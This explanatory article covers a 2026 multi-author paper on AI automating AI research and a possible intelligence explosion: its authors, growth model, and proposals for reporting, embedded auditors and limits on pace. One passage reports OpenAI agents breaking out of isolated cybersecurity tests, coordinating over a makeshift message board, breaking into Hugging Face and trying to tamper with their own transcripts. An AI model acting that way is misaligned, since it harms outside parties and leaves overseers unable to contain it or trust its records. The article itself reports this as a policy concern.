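Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft coauthored a paper, published on 28 September 2026, that urges governments to oversee, and if necessary slow, those companies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is about the growing use of AI to do AI research and development (R&D). It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper was the most prominent joint text since *Frontier AI Regulation* to combine lab authors with demands on governments.

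### Who wrote and published it

Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, attributes the paper to the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP) at the University of Cambridge. GovAI published a summary on its website the same day. Of the 22 authors, Alan Chan of GovAI is listed first and Sören Mindermann of CASP last. Both have an asterisk, which probably means they led the work. Mindermann was also listed last, with an asterisk, on the 2024 *Science* article.

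| Printed employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark; Anton Korinek (also University of Virginia) |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| CASP | Sören Mindermann; Christoph Winter (also Institute for Law & AI) |
| GovAI | Alan Chan; Sam Manning (also Foundation for American Innovation) |
| University of Toronto and Vector Institute | Geoffrey Hinton, Sheila McIlraith |
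| University of Oxford | Hilary Greaves, Ben Bariach, Philip Torr |
| Other universities | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal, also Mila and LawZero), Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst), Dawn Song (Berkeley), Jeff Clune (British Columbia, also Vector Institute), Thore Graepel (University College London) |
| Other organisations | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Girish Sastry (Guidelight), Tom Davidson (Forethought), Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute) |

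Three of the 22 authors (14%) list a frontier lab as an affiliation, compared with 25% on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Splitting Korinek's credit between his two employers gives the labs a fractional count of 0.11, half the 2023 figure. Including Microsoft raises the simple share to 18%, compared with 29% under the same rule in 2023. Anthropic had no authors on the 2023 paper but has two on this one. One of them, Korinek, was a corresponding author in 2023, when he worked outside the labs.

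No author lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation, but two may still have had ties to it. A June 2026 report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level (Chan, Gabriel et al., 2026) lists Graepel's employers as Google DeepMind and University College London. He may have left the company by September or chosen to appear only as an academic. Clune declared an advisory post at Google DeepMind in 2024, and it is unclear whether he still held it in September 2026.

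Song appears only under Berkeley, although she reportedly also works for Meta. Counting Song and Graepel as company authors would bring the total to six, or 27%.

Seven of the paper's authors (Bengio, Hinton, Song, Clune, McIlraith, Torr and Mindermann) had also written the *Science* article, whose organisers apparently wanted no industry authors. Several, including Bengio and Mindermann, had also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Perhaps they thought coauthors from companies would help here, because the paper concerns work done inside companies. There is no public account of whom they invited.

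### What writing in a personal capacity covered

Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that the authors stressed that the views are their own and not their employers'. TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* attributes the same statement to the company authors in particular.

Unlike the disclaimer in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the statement does not seem to appear in the 2026 paper itself, which lists "OpenAI" under Pachocki's name.

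The newer statement, as reporters describe it, is also narrower. It separates the authors only from their employers, whereas the 2023 authors reserved the right to disagree with parts of their own paper. Presumably Pachocki and Clark therefore stand behind the whole text, though their companies have not committed to doing so.

### The argument

The GovAI paper starts with the amount of AI research that AI systems already do. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

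The authors focus on software improvements, meaning better data, algorithms and code. A company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Each generation of models would therefore do more of the research on the next.

The authors estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of words, per day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so that capacity is equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The authors say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They assume that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's.

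More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas become harder to find. The authors model the growth of software quality, *A*, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

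Averaging published estimates for three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as now.

This result depends heavily on *r*. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour, and they may be inflated because computing power also grew quickly during the years studied.

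The model leaves out computing power. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. The authors acknowledge these problems and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first writes that they say self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later adds that they consider it far from certain.

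There is little sign that the lab authors filled these gaps, although their employers hold the relevant data. The estimate of OpenAI's capacity follows a method from outside researchers, even though OpenAI's chief scientist is a coauthor, and the figures on automation come from material that the companies or others had already published. The paper calls for governments to find out how companies divide their R&D spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic could have released those numbers themselves. Pachocki and Clark wrote as individuals and may not have been free to use them, so their visible contribution was mostly to lend the paper credibility.

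However, the authors are frank about OpenAI. Their main example of AI escaping human control is the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI had already published its own accounts, so Pachocki revealed nothing new by signing. Still, three years earlier Altman had objected when a board member published much milder criticism.

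### What the authors asked for

The first of the paper's three priorities is information. Policymakers should consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including what share of research AI systems do, how fast algorithms improve, how staff oversee AI in high-stakes research decisions, and incidents involving internal systems. Existing reporting rules, such as California's SB 53, either cover internal use poorly or do not specify indicators.

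Governments could go further and require independent tests before a company uses a system internally. They could also require some companies to accept embedded auditors, who would work inside the company and follow its research as it happens. Qubit compares this to US nuclear power plants, where the regulator keeps inspectors permanently on site. The authors also cite the federal agency that supervises national banks.

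The second priority is control over the pace of AI development. The paper suggests conditions for continuing to develop or deploy AI systems, which could include a limit on how far capabilities may increase in a given period. It also calls for options to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and for running certain tests on isolated networks so that a system cannot copy itself out. It argues that countries should prepare ways to verify agreements on slowing down, because none will hold back if it suspects its rivals are cheating.

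The third priority is preparation, mostly by governments. They would write emergency plans for mass disruption of jobs, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. They would also make sure that officials use AI lawfully, and would help citizens and civil society obtain AI tools that can detect abuses.

GovAI's summary of the paper lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the ways to meet an urgent priority, while the paper itself recommends that policymakers "consider" such limits. A legislator who read only the summary might think that OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed a speed limit, when he had endorsed considering one.

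| Subject | *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Paper on automated research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Dangerous models, from development to release | Companies' internal use of AI to build better AI |
| Reporting | Could start as voluntary and become mandatory | Mandatory standard indicators |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts examine a model, particularly before release | Tests before internal use, or auditors embedded in the company |
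| Limits | No release if the developer cannot confidently reduce severe risks | Conditions on further development, possibly including a cap on capability growth |
| Enforcement | Certification, fines, exclusion from the market or licences | No penalties named |
| Who would check | A supervisory authority, not specified | Government bodies or accredited private auditors |
| Abuse that the authors fear | Companies capture the regulator | A government slows everyone except a favoured company |

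The newer requests cover more of the companies' internal work. A rule about release doesn't restrict what a lab does with a model in private, while a cap on capability growth would affect the research itself. But the September 2026 paper says much less about enforcement. An embedded auditor can see that a company has broken a rule, but someone else needs the power to stop it. The paper mentions neither fines nor licences, though requiring a company to meet a condition before it continues development would work much like a licence.

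Some of the requests had already been circulating. When suggesting options for pausing research workloads, the authors cite the 2024 paper on computing power by Sastry, then at OpenAI, and colleagues. Sastry also coauthored the new paper.

### What the companies had already accepted

In July 2026, employees raised the issue of the speed of AI development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: evaluators from outside organisations embedded in the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

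Pachocki and Clark were therefore asking for independent evaluators to have access that their employers had promised 16 days earlier. HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that both companies had already accepted such evaluators. The paper would make this access compulsory, so a company could not withdraw it when the findings became awkward. Amodei's essay also favours a slower pace, but its second step relied on companies coordinating with each other, while the paper would give governments the tools to slow development.

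In May, Clark (2026) wrote in his own newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and that he doubted society was ready.

The order was reversed in 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared before the companies made their White House commitments. Its lab authors therefore took a greater risk than Pachocki and Clark, whom nobody could accuse of embarrassing their employers by asking for embedded auditors.

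The companies did not necessarily shape the paper. The authors draw parts of their reporting proposal from a March 2026 paper on measuring R&D automation by Chan, Greaves and three others, none of whom is listed here with a lab. On embedded auditors, they cite an early 2026 paper whose first author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in 2024. Both papers came out months before Amodei's essay. The labs and the joint paper's authors may have taken up the same outside ideas, some of them from former lab employees.

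Drafting probably also began before 12 September, although the authors cite several documents from that month and must have revised the text until shortly before publication. It is unclear when Pachocki and Clark joined. The commitments also do not explain why Horvitz or Song took part, since HotNews.ro mentions commitments only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Seniority

Most of the frontier-lab staff who coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023 were policy researchers, such as Brundage and O'Keefe at OpenAI and Barnhart and Ho at Google DeepMind. Horvitz was an exception, since he was already Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The 2026 paper's frontier-lab coauthors were OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic cofounder, and an economist who also holds a university post.

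Unlike a policy researcher who endorses licensing, Pachocki is a chief scientist warning about automated research, which his own staff are trying to build. Companies also find it harder to dismiss a chief scientist's views as those of one employee among thousands.

The paper is also poor evidence about publication review, since a reviewer is unlikely to refuse an executive. It doesn't show whether a junior policy researcher at OpenAI could have written the same text, because none is among the 22 authors. The senior lab authors may have written less of it than their counterparts did in 2023, since both asterisks belong to people outside the labs.

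### Reactions and later proposals

Of the paper's proposals, mandatory indicators are likely to have wide support among researchers, and a cap on capabilities much less. In an interview study from earlier in 2026, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger found that nearly all the researchers favoured transparency measures but that they disagreed about red lines, meaning fixed limits that AI developers may not cross.

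HotNews.ro notes that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part. He may not have been invited.

Song publicly defended the argument. A Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), quotes her telling The Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability is no longer enough. The report identifies her as a Meta vice president, although she was acting in a personal capacity.

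Some critics distrust warnings from the industry whoever signs them. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that AI companies themselves imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Having lab authors on a paper that mentions extinction makes that suspicion easier to hold. But the paper traces the idea of machines designing better machines to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966, long before these companies existed. Also, 18 of its 22 authors list no AI company as an employer.

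The American government was an unreceptive audience. President Trump had rejected calls for further AI regulation, saying that existing rules were enough and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* contrasts the paper with his speech to the United Nations, where he refused any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A company's staff risk less by asking for binding rules when nobody expects the government to adopt them soon, though the paper also addressed other countries.

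The day after the paper's publication, Trump and six company leaders signed the voluntary White House accord. In *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the accord as permission for the labs to meet and agree on safety standards, and as a call to finish the work on embedded evaluators. There is no evidence that the paper influenced the accord, which officials and companies must have prepared earlier.

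The commitments were then implemented slowly. In November, Zvi referred in *AI #195* to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that he thought they were not fully embedded.

No later joint proposal with frontier-lab authors and similar prominence seems to have appeared by early December. The closest was a proposal from OpenAI alone. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the company published figures in late November showing how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and pretraining is the first long stage of training. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to measure the pace of progress. These figures are close to the standard indicators in the September paper, except that companies would report them voluntarily.
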